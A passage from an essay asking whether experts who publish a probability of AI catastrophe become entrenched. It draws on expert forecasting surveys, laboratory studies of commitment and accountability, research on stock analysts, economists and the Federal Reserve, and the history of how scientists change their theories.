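In 2025 the average expert gave a 28% chance to the slow scenario, 23% to the rapid one and the rest to something in between. If the risk in the middle scenario lies between the other two, the overall probability of catastrophe by 2100 is roughly 4–8%. This estimate is rough because it combines averages with medians from different surveys. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe of the same size by the same date. The difference doesn't necessarily mean that experts have become less worried, because the tournament recruited people who study these dangers, while more than half of LEAP's experts are economists or policy specialists.

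Splitting the question by scenario also lets us apply Carlsmith's check on foreseeable updates. An expert who agrees with the two medians for 2100 and thinks slow and rapid progress equally likely should say 6% now, and 10% if rapid progress arrives. Hinton, Amodei and Hubinger have not publicly given such a pair of numbers. But LEAP has asked this question only once, so we can't yet tell from the panel whether anonymous experts update their own probabilities of catastrophe.

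An earlier test may come from smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. Experts thought that such an event, if it happens, has an even chance of coming by 2035. It wouldn't necessarily raise everyone's p(doom). Some panelists expected warning events to lead to protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity, so they might reasonably lower their estimates after a disaster that governments took seriously.

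### A lecture at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, gave a talk at Harvard, answered challenges from the physicist Greg Kestin and took questions from the audience. Kestin and Soares polled the audience anonymously before and after the event, which lasted about an hour, and matched the before and after answers of 89 people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the average probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

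People who were new to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, and the group's average rose by 12 points. Of the 32 who had heard a great deal, seven raised their estimate and one lowered it. Of the ten who described themselves as experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

These experts probably changed their estimates little because they had heard the arguments before. That is a simpler explanation than entrenchment, and they had no audience to defend a position to. An argument that a person has already weighed isn't new evidence, so hearing it again shouldn't change their estimate. The same goes for many of the experts in the 2022 tournament. When a well-known researcher updates less than the public after a debate or a bestselling book, that alone isn't a sign of entrenchment.

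The newcomers may have been the ones who responded badly. They had listened mainly to one persuasive advocate, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous poll. Those who had heard little beforehand also became more confident, by 0.8 on a five-point scale. The experts may also have moved more than the results show, because the poll offered ranges instead of exact numbers, and a change from 42% to 58% would have stayed within one range.

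## Laboratory experiments on commitment to a stated view

Hinton volunteered his p(doom), while the LEAP panelists agreed to give forecasts without publicity, so any difference in how they update could reflect who chose to speak publicly rather than the effect of doing so. Experimenters can rule this out by randomly assigning who states a view before new information arrives. Psychologists and economists have done this mostly with students, who judged lines, peas and their own verbal skill.

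### Lines on a card

Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, asked 101 New York University students which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Each student made 18 judgments with the lines in view and 18 from memory. On 12 of each 18, three other people all gave the same, clearly wrong answer, so each student had 24 chances to follow the others in an error.

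Some students sat in a room with three others who were working for the experimenters. The rest sat behind partitions and pressed buttons. They saw lights on a panel that they thought showed other students' answers, but the experimenters controlled the lights.

Deutsch and Gerard also varied what the students did before learning the others' answers. Some wrote nothing. Some wrote their own judgment on an unsigned sheet that they later threw away, and others wrote it on a sheet that they signed and knew they would hand to the experimenter. A fourth group, included only in the anonymous setting, wrote it on a Magic Pad, which wipes clean when the user lifts its plastic cover. The table shows the average number of times, out of 24, that a student went along with the wrong answer.

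| Before learning the others' answers | Anonymous | Face to face |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote nothing | 5.92 | 7.08 |
| Wrote on an erasable pad | 3.90 | – |
| Wrote on unsigned paper | 1.37 | 1.67 |
| Wrote on signed paper | 1.38 | 2.52 |

Students who wrote their view on paper followed the others much less often than students who wrote nothing. In the anonymous setting, they erred on 6% of the 24 opportunities, compared with about a quarter for those who wrote nothing. Signing the sheet and handing it in made no further difference. Face to face, the signers even made more errors than the students who threw their sheets away, a statistically significant difference. Taken at face value, these results mean that writing a view down produces the whole effect, and making it public adds nothing or even weakens it.

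Deutsch and Gerard had predicted that public commitment would be stronger than private commitment, and they had another explanation for the results. They suspected that students who wrote on ordinary paper felt that other people could see their answers. The pad was closer to a private commitment, because the experimenters had convinced its users that nobody else would know what they had written. The pad cut errors by 2.0, compared with 4.5 for paper. If Deutsch and Gerard were right, a bit less than half of paper's effect came from the writing and the rest from a real or imagined audience. But this was a hunch they formed after seeing the results. Paper also left students' earlier answers in view, which might have made them more confident in those answers.

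The pad may have worked partly by keeping students' memories of their first answers from changing. A student who has written down "B" can't later believe that they saw "C" all along. Students who wrote nothing made more errors when they judged from memory, but this difference shrank or disappeared in the groups that wrote on paper.

Sticking to a first answer made these students more accurate, because the people contradicting them were wrong. The risk of giving in to others was clearest in another group, which wrote nothing down and stayed anonymous but could win Broadway tickets if its members made few errors in total. Those students went along with the wrong answer an average of 12.5 times out of 24, twice as often as anonymous students with no shared prize, and about half of them mentioned feeling an obligation to the others. So participants in the 2022 tournament may still have felt loyal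 to their teams, despite their mostly anonymous usernames.

An AI researcher whose colleagues all say 2% might likewise find it easier to keep an estimate of 20% after writing it down. Whether that is good depends on what the colleagues know. Three people who agree about the length of a line are usually right, so even in this experiment it was reasonable to give their answers some weight.

### Peas in a bowl

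Commitment can also make people ignore good information. Falk and Zimmermann (2011), in *Preferences for Consistency*, showed 54 students at the University of Bonn a bowl of 3,000 peas and paid them up to €10 for guessing the number accurately. Every student then received the average guess of an earlier group, 2,615, as a hint, with a note that such averages are often close to the truth. Before getting the hint, 28 of the students had written down a first estimate, which the experimenter came round and recorded. The other 26 had only looked at the bowl for about as long. None of the students knew that a hint was coming.

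The students who had written an estimate made less use of the hint. About 28% of their final answers were within 300 of 2,615, compared with 54% in the other group. Their answers were on average 512 peas further from the truth, which cost them money. The hint was closer to the truth than the first estimates of 23 of these 28 students, yet many repeated their first estimate or stayed close to it.

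The students who had to write something down gave less accurate final answers than those who wrote nothing. Falk and Zimmermann use this result to answer the objection that writing makes people think harder and so gives them better grounds for trusting themselves. Harder thinking, they argue, should have made the final answers more accurate. An objection that is harder to dismiss is that the students who wrote nothing may never have settled on a number, and so had no estimate to give up. In that case the experiment compares people who have a definite estimate with people who don't, and an expert can have a definite p(doom) without telling anyone.

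### Whether the effect needs an audience

The experimenter saw the first estimates, so the students could have stuck to them either to look consistent to the experimenter or because they themselves disliked being inconsistent. In 2011 Falk and Zimmermann emphasized the first explanation. They reasoned that both groups had formed a belief while looking at the bowl, so a purely private dislike of inconsistency should have affected both equally. Their argument assumes that writing a belief down doesn't make it firmer, but the erasable-pad results suggest that it does.

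Falk and Zimmermann later put more weight on the inner motive, the wish to agree with oneself. In *Information Processing and Commitment* (2018), they again report that people who write down an initial estimate end up with substantially less accurate beliefs, and they conclude that "an internal desire to act consistently" explains this well. If nobody will ever see a person's first estimate, this desire should remain, but concern for reputation should disappear except in people who imagine an audience.

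If the 2018 conclusion is right, keeping forecasts private won't eliminate entrenchment. A LEAP panelist who types a probability into a survey has made a private commitment, and may defend it to themselves next time. Withholding names removes only the fear of looking inconsistent to others. Suppose that publishing a number reduces an expert's update by three points, and that the proportions from Deutsch and Gerard's pad condition apply, which nobody has shown. Keeping the number private would then restore a little over half of the three points. If the motive is entirely internal, it would restore none.

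*Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs* cites a finding that people become less sensitive to new information after making a choice. *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias* points to studies in which people favoured evidence for their existing view even in simple perceptual tasks, where they were unlikely to have a personal stake in the answer. Some of what looks like pride in an old forecast may therefore be a general feature of how people take in evidence after making a decision.

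How someone comes to make a statement could also matter. Kiesler and Sakumura (1966), in *A Test of a Model for Commitment*, paid people different amounts to do something consistent with what they already believed, then gave everyone a strong argument for the other side. Those paid more resisted the argument less. Kiesler and Sakumura proposed that well-paid people can attribute the act to the money, while poorly paid people have to see it as their own choice. By this logic, an expert who posts a p(doom) on X unprompted is more committed to it than a panelist who gives one in a survey that pays $2,000 a year.

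### Why an audience might want consistency

In Falk and Zimmermann's 2011 model, a person who cares about reputation could knowingly give the worse answer. The person chooses between red and blue, receives new information, and chooses again. The right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. A share α of people know the right answer from the start, and the rest have only hints. Everyone wants to be seen as one of the people who know, and β is how strongly they want it.

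Suppose everyone sticks to their first choice. Observers then assign probability α to someone who sticks being a person who knows, and conclude that anyone who switches doesn't know. Sticking therefore brings a reputational gain of αβ. If a person chose red but now thinks it only 30% likely to be right, switching would raise their chance of being right from 30% to 70%, a gain of 0.4, so they stay with red if αβ is at least 0.4. In general, they stay if αβ ≥ 1 − 2l, where l is their current credence in the first choice. Stronger evidence against that choice lowers l and increases the gain from switching, but someone for whom αβ is 1 or more will stay whatever they learn.

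To test whether audiences reward consistency, Falk and Zimmermann told students that the letter "e" appeared the same number of times in two texts, then asked them to estimate the number in each. They then asked 32 other students each to hire one of two estimators for a similar task. The employers saw only how far apart each candidate's two estimates were, and 75% hired the more consistent one. The estimators had anticipated this preference. Their two answers differed by 17 on average, compared with 54 in a group that had no employer.

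When nobody was hiring, the more consistent students were also more accurate, so the employers' rule was sensible. But among the students who wanted the job, consistency no longer predicted accuracy, because poor estimators had learned to repeat themselves. *Consistency as a Signal of Skills*, a later article by Falk and Zimmermann, also argues that consistency signals ability. Readers who admire an expert for a steady p(doom) may give other experts a reason to keep theirs steady, which would make steadiness a poor sign of accuracy.

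However, the number of e's didn't change between the two estimates. Falk and Zimmermann expect consistency to lose its appeal when everyone can see that circumstances have changed, since sticking to an old view then looks rigid. They think this is why politicians try so hard to explain a change of mind. An expert who has found a mistake in their own reasoning could therefore be tempted to wait until some news gives them another reason to cite for the change.

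### Answers given in passing

People may feel bound even by statements that they didn't think of as commitments. In another of Falk and Zimmermann's experiments, 64 students filled in a questionnaire and then received €15, any part of which they could give to charity. Half of the questionnaires included a hypothetical question about how much the student would give in such a situation. Students who answered it said €4.27 on average and later gave an average of €5.38, while students who hadn't seen the question gave an average of €7.63. Almost two-thirds of those who answered the question gave exactly the amount they had stated.

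They also asked 47 students whether everybody deserves a second chance, including dangerous criminals, and then whether a particular murderer should stay in prison until he died. Sixty-eight percent wanted him never to be released, compared with 92% of 48 students who were asked only the second question. Decisions about donations and punishment depend more on preference than on fact, so these results bear less directly on forecasting than the pea experiment does. But they suggest that an offhand answer to a podcast host could influence a later, more careful estimate. An interviewer might also get a different p(doom) by first asking whether AI will cure most diseases than by first asking about extinction.

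### Committing to a prediction

Committing to a view makes people update more when the evidence can contradict that view. *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs* (Ebersole, 2019) reports a series of experiments in which people attempted a hard set of anagrams. Some predicted beforehand how well they would do, and others said afterwards what they had expected. Those who answered afterwards gave expectations closer to their actual scores, as one would expect if hindsight had distorted their memories. Those who had committed in advance faced a larger gap between prediction and result, and they changed their opinion of their verbal ability more.

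Ebersole ran the first experiment twice with the same outcome. The larger gap between prediction and result seemed to explain the effect, while shifting memories of how people had first rated their ability did not. The effect was also strongest in people who tested their own predictions directly. In the last experiment, some people committed to how they would judge new scientific studies before knowing what the studies had found. People normally think better of a study that agrees with them, but among those who had committed, initial beliefs didn't predict how they rated the evidence, and they updated more.

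More updating isn't always better, since one bad score on a set of anagrams is weak evidence about a person's verbal ability. Still, these results are compatible with the pea experiment because the participants had committed to different things. The students in the pea experiment had stated their conclusion, so using the hint meant abandoning it. Ebersole's participants had stated what they expected to see, or how much a result would count, so consistency required them to accept the result.

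An expert can commit to a probability of AI catastrophe, such as "My p(doom) is 10%," or to how evidence would change that probability. New evidence can give the expert a reason to abandon the first kind of commitment. To make the second kind, the expert could say in advance that a certain safety test is three times as likely to fail if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. If the test then fails, an expert who started at 10% has to move to 25% to be consistent, or explain why the test no longer counts. Nobody has tried this with p(doom), and it works only for evidence that people can describe before it arrives.

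### Justifying a view before and after stating it

Before running forecasting tournaments, Philip Tetlock studied accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's views to someone. In a 1983 experiment, people judged the evidence from a murder trial. People tend to give too much weight to whatever they read first in such tasks, and accountability removed that tendency. According to a summary of Tetlock's review *Accountability*, accountability helped only those who knew before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify themselves.

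The audience's opinions also matter. In another of the 1983 studies, people who expected to justify their views to a liberal or a conservative moved their stated positions towards that person's, but didn't think about the issue in any more complex way. When they didn't know the audience's views, their positions didn't shift, but they considered more sides of the question, apparently to prepare for objections from any side.

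Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, also considered people who had already committed themselves to a view. They predicted that people with no earlier position would tell an audience what it wanted to hear if they knew its views, and would think more flexibly if they didn't. People who had already taken a position would spend most of their effort justifying it. Their experiment supported all three predictions. Being answerable to someone can therefore make the same person more open-minded before they announce a view and more defensive afterwards.

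Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and concluded that only certain kinds of accountability encourage self-critical thought. Accountability helps most when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know and who cares about accuracy and how they reached their judgment. Tetlock and Jae Il Kim had found in 1987 that accountability could also improve the calibration of people's probability estimates.

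Publishing a p(doom) could therefore improve an expert's first estimate but worsen later ones. Someone who knows that both sceptics and worried researchers will question their first estimate has good reason to think it through. After publication, they have a position to protect, and often an audience that follows them because of it. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock said that accountability works only if people feel no pressure to justify what they have said or done before, a condition that an expert with a famous number can't easily meet.

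Tetlock also described "elastic-band shifts" to Beck, in which people move towards an audience's view and return to their earlier view when the audience has gone. An expert who says 5% to investors and 20% to safety researchers may be doing this. He added that such shifts are sometimes deliberate, but that people also drift towards what they take to be the social centre without noticing.

### How reliable the experiments are

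The samples are small. Deutsch and Gerard found no difference between signed and unsigned paper, but their anonymous groups had 11 to 15 people each, too few to rule out a moderate one. In the pea experiment, students who had committed themselves ended up on average 464 peas further from the hint than the others. Falk and Zimmermann report a p-value just under 0.02 from a regression, which implies that the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 80 to 850 peas. A test less sensitive to extreme guesses gave a p-value of almost 0.07, which most researchers wouldn't count as significant. The experiment therefore supports a harmful effect of commitment but leaves its size very uncertain.

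Cognitive dissonance theory explains an inner wish for consistency by proposing that people feel uncomfortable when they act against their beliefs and often change the beliefs to fit. In a classic test, people write an essay against their own opinion. The theory predicts that those who felt free to refuse will change their opinion more than those who had no choice. The theory had a setback in 2024, when David Vaidis, Willem Sleegers and colleagues published a replication with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. The two groups' attitudes didn't differ significantly.

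However, people who wrote against their own opinion ended up with different attitudes from people who wrote about something neutral. So putting a view in writing seems to influence what people think, but dissonance may not be the reason. Vaidis and colleagues studied statements that people disagreed with, whereas an expert who publishes a p(doom) presumably believes it. Their result is therefore a reason to doubt one explanation of the pea experiment, but it doesn't make the experiment's main finding more or less certain.

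### From students to experts

Professionals sometimes react to accountability differently from students. INFORMS's *Accountability Keeps Decisions More Honest –Sometimes– Says Study of Two Professions* (2000) describes a study in which auditors and salespeople making a decision distorted new information in favour of whichever option was ahead at the time. The auditors did this even though their job is to be impartial. Making the participants accountable reduced the distortion only among the salespeople, and only to a limited extent.

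*Do the Right Thing*, a study of the advertising industry, suggests that how professionals make decisions depends on whom they feel they answer to. Supervisors are likely to be pleased by numbers in an agency's research department and by empathy and personal judgment in its creative department. When staff have to justify a decision, they may fall back on their own department's approach. A safety researcher and a chip executive who must each defend a p(doom) in public might similarly become more typical of their own side, even if neither had stated a number before.

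Several differences between the laboratory and AI risk suggest that entrenchment could be worse among experts. The students in the pea experiment had held their estimates for a few minutes and would never see most of the other people in the room again, whereas an expert may have built a career, a following or a company on an estimate. The students also got a hint in the same units as their answer, from someone who told them it was probably good, and they lost money if they ignored it. No one can give Hinton a reliable p(doom). He has to work out for himself what a new model or a failed safety test implies, which gives him much more room to decide that his estimate should stay the same.

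Experts also have defences that the students lacked. They can think for weeks, discuss the evidence with people who disagree, and publish reasons for a revision, whereas the students could only hand in another number. Because p(doom) is a probability, an expert can also move a few points at a time, without openly reversing their position as someone switching from red to blue must.

Publication may also affect experts less than laboratory participants because it comes later in their thinking. Participants often first think about a question when the experimenter asks for an estimate. An AI researcher has usually thought about the risk for years, and has probably told friends and colleagues a number before telling a journalist. If most entrenchment comes from settling on a view and getting used to it, much of it will have happened before the number is published. An experiment that randomly assigned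 such researchers to publish or stay silent might then find almost no difference between the groups, even if both were slow to update.

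## Economists, stock analysts and central bankers on the record

The students who guessed the number of peas had little at stake in their first answers. Stock analysts and economic forecasters publish forecasts for a living, often under their own names and for many years. The outcomes are also known within months, so researchers can check whether the people who revised less were less accurate in the end.

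### Analysts who were wrong on their own

Sell-side analysts work for brokerage firms and forecast companies' earnings for investors. In *Do Sell-Side Stock Analysts Exhibit Escalation of Commitment?*, Beshears and Milkman (2011) asked what these analysts do when they take an unusual view and the next earnings report contradicts it.

In their example, most analysts expect a company to earn $1.00 a share in the first quarter. Analyst A forecasts $1.10 for the quarter and $4.40 for the year, while analyst B forecasts $1.00 and $4.00. The company reports $0.90. B cuts the yearly forecast to $3.84, taking off 10 cents for the bad quarter and six more because the rest of the year now looks worse. A missed by twice as much but cuts the yearly forecast only to $4.19, taking off 20 cents for the quarter and one cent for the rest of the year.

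Beshears and Milkman looked for this pattern in 130,499 pairs of forecasts that 6,202 analysts made between 1990 and 2008. Each pair was an analyst's last yearly forecast before a quarterly report and the first new one after it. For every extra ten cents of surprise, analysts whose quarterly forecast had matched the median moved their yearly forecast by 5.7 cents. Analysts whose quarterly forecast had been one standard deviation from the median, on the wrong side, moved theirs by 3.8 cents, a third less. Beshears and Milkman controlled for the size of each analyst's miss.

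It also compares each analyst with the same analyst's forecasts for the same company at other times, so the result can't come from some analysts always being slow to update. But analysts chose when to depart from the consensus, and they may have done so when they knew something that others didn't, in which case sticking to their view would have been sensible.

To test this, Beshears and Milkman recalculated the forecasts as if the wrong-side analysts had responded like everyone else. The recalculated forecasts were more accurate on average. The forecasts would have been most accurate if these analysts had responded to the bad news slightly more than their colleagues did.

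Clients don't seem to reward conviction, which was another possible explanation for analysts holding out. *Institutional Investor* magazine surveys analysts' clients and names about 380 "All-Americans" a year, and the title goes with higher pay. An analyst with no previous title and average habits had a 4.0% chance of getting one, and the chance was 0.3 percentage points lower for an analyst who stuck to mistaken views one standard deviation more often. The drop was about the same when holding out made the later forecast more accurate. Yet analysts who had often been on the wrong side of the median were more likely to win a title, other things being equal. Clients seem to like an unusual opinion but dislike it when an analyst clings to one after bad news.

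The analysts' stubbornness made their forecasts less accurate and probably lost them some recognition, so it looks more like a mistake than a strategy. It is less clear whether publication caused the mistake, because everyone in the data had published. Beshears and Milkman suggest four possible causes: commitment to a published opinion, anchoring on an earlier number, giving too much weight to one's own research, and giving too little attention to earnings reports. The last three could also affect an analyst who never published a forecast.

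Some organisations overcome a person's commitment to a decision by replacing that person. Beshears and Milkman cite a study of 132 California banks over nine years, in which executive turnover predicted write-offs of bad loans, but write-offs didn't predict turnover. New executives presumably found it easier to give up on loans they hadn't approved.

### Forecasts with and without names

Economists' forecasts allow a rough comparison between people who forecast under their own names and people who forecast anonymously. The newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* prints its forecasters' names, as did *Business Week* in its survey. The Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs, publishes individual answers under code numbers. If reputation distorts forecasts, the surveys that print names should show more distortion.

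In *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, Lamont studied the *Business Week* survey and found that economists made more radical and less accurate forecasts as they became older and more established. The data covered 118 economists from 1971 to 1992, according to The University of Chicago Magazine. For every ten years of age, their forecasts of economic growth were another 0.22 percentage points from the consensus, a noticeable gap when growth is usually 2% or 3%.

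*Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) reports that the pattern didn't appear in the survey without names. It suggests that a difference in the surveys' methods could explain why its results contradict Lamont's. Publishing names is an obvious candidate, since established economists gain no attention from an odd forecast that readers can't trace to them. But the surveys may also attract different people. The cleanest test would compare the same economist's answers in a named survey and an unnamed one, but that is hard for outsiders to do because the unnamed survey identifies forecasters by code number.

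The Blue Chip survey offers some support for the idea that forecasters seek publicity. David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum argued in 1999 that some employers pay forecasters partly for the attention they attract, and found that forecasters' distance from the Blue Chip consensus varied by industry as this would predict. Forecasters may also have little accuracy to lose by standing out. Mitchell and Pearce (2004), in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, found that most economists on the *Wall Street Journal*'s panel couldn't beat a random walk, which in effect predicts that rates will stay where they are. Having little accuracy to lose makes it easier for forecasters to seek attention, and the same is true of experts who state a p(doom).

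These results concern how unusual a forecast is, which is different from how slowly it changes. An economist who ignores news that colleagues follow will end up with unusual forecasts, but so will one who exaggerates on purpose, and Lamont's finding is consistent with both explanations.

Nordhaus found that economic forecasts move in predictable steps, but many of the forecasts that economists study are averages, and an average can be slow to update even when the individual forecasters aren't. In *Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2017) tested whether people's revisions predict their later errors. They found that individual forecasters typically overreact to their own news while the consensus underreacts. Suppose some news justifies raising an inflation forecast by one point, but only half of all economists have seen it. If those who have seen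 it raise their forecasts by 1.4 points and the rest don't move, the average rises by only 0.7, so the group underreacts even though everyone who saw the news overreacted. The median p(doom) in a survey could stay nearly still for the same reason, even if none of the experts surveyed were entrenched.

### Why newcomers might exaggerate and veterans hold back

*Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996) offers a theory of when a reputation should make people slow to update. In its model, a manager repeatedly adjusts an investment, and observers use the adjustments to judge how good the manager is at learning.

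Suppose some forecasters get good information and others get poor information, and only the forecasters know which kind they get. All start from the same conventional guess. When the first information arrives, able forecasters trust it and revise their guess a lot, while weak forecasters know theirs is unreliable and revise only a little. The public can therefore take a large early revision as a sign of ability.

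After a few rounds, an able forecaster is close to the truth and needs only small corrections, while a weak one is still learning. A large revision at that point suggests that the forecaster's earlier information was bad.

A numerical version shows the switch. Say that growth next year could plausibly be a percentage point above or below the conventional guess. Each month, an able forecaster gets a new reading of it that is typically off by one point, and a weak forecaster gets one that is typically off by three. If both update correctly, Bayes' rule gives these typical revisions, in percentage points:

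| Revision | Able forecaster | Weak forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Second | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Fourth | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Tenth | 0.10 | 0.16 |

Now suppose the forecasters also want to look capable. A weak newcomer will exaggerate the first revision, and a capable newcomer has to exaggerate too to stand out. By the tenth round, both have a reason to revise by less than their information warrants. Prendergast and Stole's manager likewise exaggerates at first and later becomes unwilling to change course when new information arrives. The manager in the model is calculating, but Prendergast and Stole connect the result to psychologists' work on cognitive dissonance. An observer would have trouble telling such a manager from someone who can't admit a mistake.

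Suppose an expert has said 10% for ten years and now privately believes 25%. Announcing 25% would suggest that ten years of study had left the expert far from the answer, so the model predicts a smaller public move, perhaps to 13%. A newcomer with the same evidence might announce 30%. The veteran should hold back less when there is visible news, as Falk and Zimmermann also expect. In this model, the reason is that even the ablest expert would have to make a large revision. The veteran should also hold back less on a related question, having no earlier answer to it.

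Hinton's record fits the model loosely. He has kept his probability of catastrophe at 10–20% while changing his timeline much more. But he had also talked about the timeline for years, and the model doesn't explain why he would protect only one of the two numbers. Kokotajlo fits badly, because he has changed his forecast date about eleven times since 2018. His readers judge him partly by how openly he revises, which removes the incentive the model depends on.

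The evidence from working forecasters is also mixed. Beshears and Milkman found no significant link between an analyst's experience and stubbornness. Earlier research found that newcomers stay closer to the consensus than veteran analysts do, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that newcomers exaggerate. One explanation is that many newcomers don't yet know how good they are. Theorists have shown that experts who are unsure of their ability tend to conform, while those who know it may exaggerate. Prendergast and Stole's theory might therefore describe confident young researchers better than unsure ones.

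Ehrbeck and Waldmann (1996), in *Why Are Professional Forecasters Biased?*, tested a similar idea directly. They reasoned that forecasters will copy the forecast patterns typical of able colleagues, because the public can judge them by those patterns before the outcome is known. If able forecasters rarely made large revisions, for instance, the others would revise too little to resemble them. But the forecasters' biases resembled the habits of inaccurate colleagues, and Ehrbeck and Waldmann rejected their strategic models in favour of psychological explanations. As with the stock analysts, the errors seem to have been genuine mistakes rather than attempts to look able.

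### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee sets interest rates at the US central bank, the Federal Reserve. It has 19 members when every seat is filled, 12 of whom vote at any one time. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, amid pressure from Congress, most members learned that typed transcripts had survived. The Fed soon agreed to publish them with a five-year delay and later extended the policy to future meetings, so members knew that the public would eventually read what they said.

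Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had warned Congress that publication would discourage people from trying out half-formed ideas and would leave "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Ellen Meade's *The FOMC* (2005) compares what members said in the transcripts with how they voted. The rate of formal dissent was 7.5%, but in private discussions of the short-term interest rate, members disagreed with Greenspan's proposal about 30% of the time.

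Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, compared meetings before and after the change and found that members became less willing to voice dissent. In an earlier version (2004), they reported the effect for opinions on both the current interest rate and the "bias", the committee's stated leaning about future moves.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) used software to analyse what members said in the four years on either side of the change, in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*. After the change, there was less back-and-forth, and members gave longer, more scripted speeches. In the part of the meeting where members chose a policy, the average member spoke 30% more words but made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions. Members also cited 45% more numbers.

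Other things changed in the 1990s, including the economy and the Fed's habit of lightly editing the transcripts, so Hansen and colleagues compared newer members with veterans at the same meetings, reasoning that people with shorter track records have more to prove. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, once said that a young, ambitious bank president with a family to feed opposes the Fed's governors more moderately.

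In the opening discussion of the economy, for which members prepare for weeks, newcomers raised a wider range of topics after 1993. They also increased their use of numbers by 48% relative to colleagues with twenty more years at the Fed. In the policy discussion, where Greenspan spoke first and others had to respond, newcomers' questions fell by 52% and their statements by 34%, again relative to the veterans. The software's estimate of the chance that a newcomer would go along with Greenspan rose by about three percentage points. Publicity seems to have made newer members better prepared but more deferential.

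The evidence for deference is the weaker of the two. Agreement, estimated from the topics members discussed, didn't change significantly for the committee as a whole. When Hansen and colleagues applied the newcomer comparison to Meade and Stasavage's record of voiced dissent, the result was in the same direction but wasn't statistically significant. Members may also have moved some arguments outside the meetings. Greenspan used to visit the other governors individually in the week before a meeting. But the results were stronger among the regional bank presidents, who worked in other cities and had fewer chances to talk to him informally.

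### Saying less and updating less

The transcripts record what members said, and a member who stops dissenting in public may still be changing their mind in private. Laurence Meyer, a Fed governor in the late 1990s, wrote that he listened closely to the discussion because "it could change my mind, even if it could not change my vote". He might come to disagree with Greenspan one morning and still vote with him, and the public record would suggest that his view was settled. The University of Texas's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) describes lasting differences in members' beliefs about how many jobs must be lost to bring inflation down, which don't show in the committee's near-unanimous votes.

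Meade and Stasavage's result is therefore evidence that publicity makes experts say less, but it doesn't show that they update less. In Prendergast and Stole's model, too, the veteran updates correctly and only the public action lags. If AI experts behave like this, their private credences would update correctly but their published p(doom)s would lag, which would still mislead readers who rely on them.

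One member's silence could still slow other members' updating. Greenspan worried that if members stopped asking questions and testing rough ideas, their colleagues would have less to learn from. Hansen and colleagues tested this by measuring whose topics the others took up later. After 1993, newcomers' topics became better predictors of what Greenspan and the rest of the committee went on to discuss. The extra preparation seems to have at least made up for the lost spontaneity, although members can take up a colleague's topic without being persuaded.

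Outsiders also couldn't read what the members said until five years later. An AI researcher who posts a number on X gets a reaction within minutes and usually hasn't spent weeks preparing for it.

### From quarterly earnings to extinction

Professional forecasters have better conditions for updating than AI experts with a p(doom), who get no regular measure of how wrong they are. The stock analysts in Beshears and Milkman's data updated their forecasts about five times a year for about four years, and could check them against each company's reported earnings every quarter. They still held on to mistaken views.

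The reputational motive should also be stronger for AI experts because there is no outcome to check their forecasts against. Investors can eventually check an analyst's accuracy, whereas an AI expert's followers can judge only by the pattern of the expert's statements. However, most AI experts earn their living from research or from running companies, so a bad p(doom) hurts their careers less than a bad earnings forecast hurts an analyst's.

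However, the analysts were stubborn when they had stood apart from their colleagues and been wrong. Hinton's 10–20% is close to the average of 16.2% among researchers in the 2023 survey, so he has no outlying position to defend, at least among researchers. The finding applies more naturally to Yampolskiy, at 99.99%, or to LeCun. Even for them, the one-third figure can't be carried over, because it describes how analysts responded to a number that is itself part of the yearly total they were forecasting.

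Researchers could run a similar test on AI forecasts whose outcomes are known. LEAP's members predicted benchmark scores that AI has since far exceeded. If the members with unusually low predictions revised their 2040 forecasts less than their colleagues did, they would be repeating the analysts' mistake even though they hadn't published under their own names. If they revised just as much, having an audience would become a more plausible cause of any stubbornness among experts who forecast publicly.

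## How scientists change position in long controversies

Scientists can defend a theory for a whole career, much longer than the few months that stock analysts defend a forecast. The physicist Max Planck thought few scientists ever abandon their theories. He wrote that a new truth wins "because its opponents eventually die" and a generation grows up that is used to it. If this claim, now known as Planck's principle, is right, the typical p(doom) among experts will change mainly when new experts replace old ones.

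Charles Darwin likewise wrote in *On the Origin of Species* (1859) that he didn't expect to convince experienced naturalists and put his hopes in "young and rising naturalists". In 1978 David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond checked when British scientists had accepted evolution. The small minority who still hadn't accepted it after 1869 were almost ten years older on average than those who had, which gives Planck some support. But among those who accepted it in the first decade, age was unrelated to how quickly they did so.

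Age is only a rough measure of how much a scientist has to defend. Older scientists have usually published more, but they also have secure jobs, so being wrong is less of a risk to them. In 1988 Peter Messeri found that older geologists had accepted plate tectonics sooner than younger ones. Jay Bhattacharya and Mikko Packalen found the opposite pattern in biomedicine, where early-career scientists are more likely to try out new ideas in their papers, according to Diverse. But scientists can try an idea in a paper without believing it, and young scientists need new topics more than established ones do.

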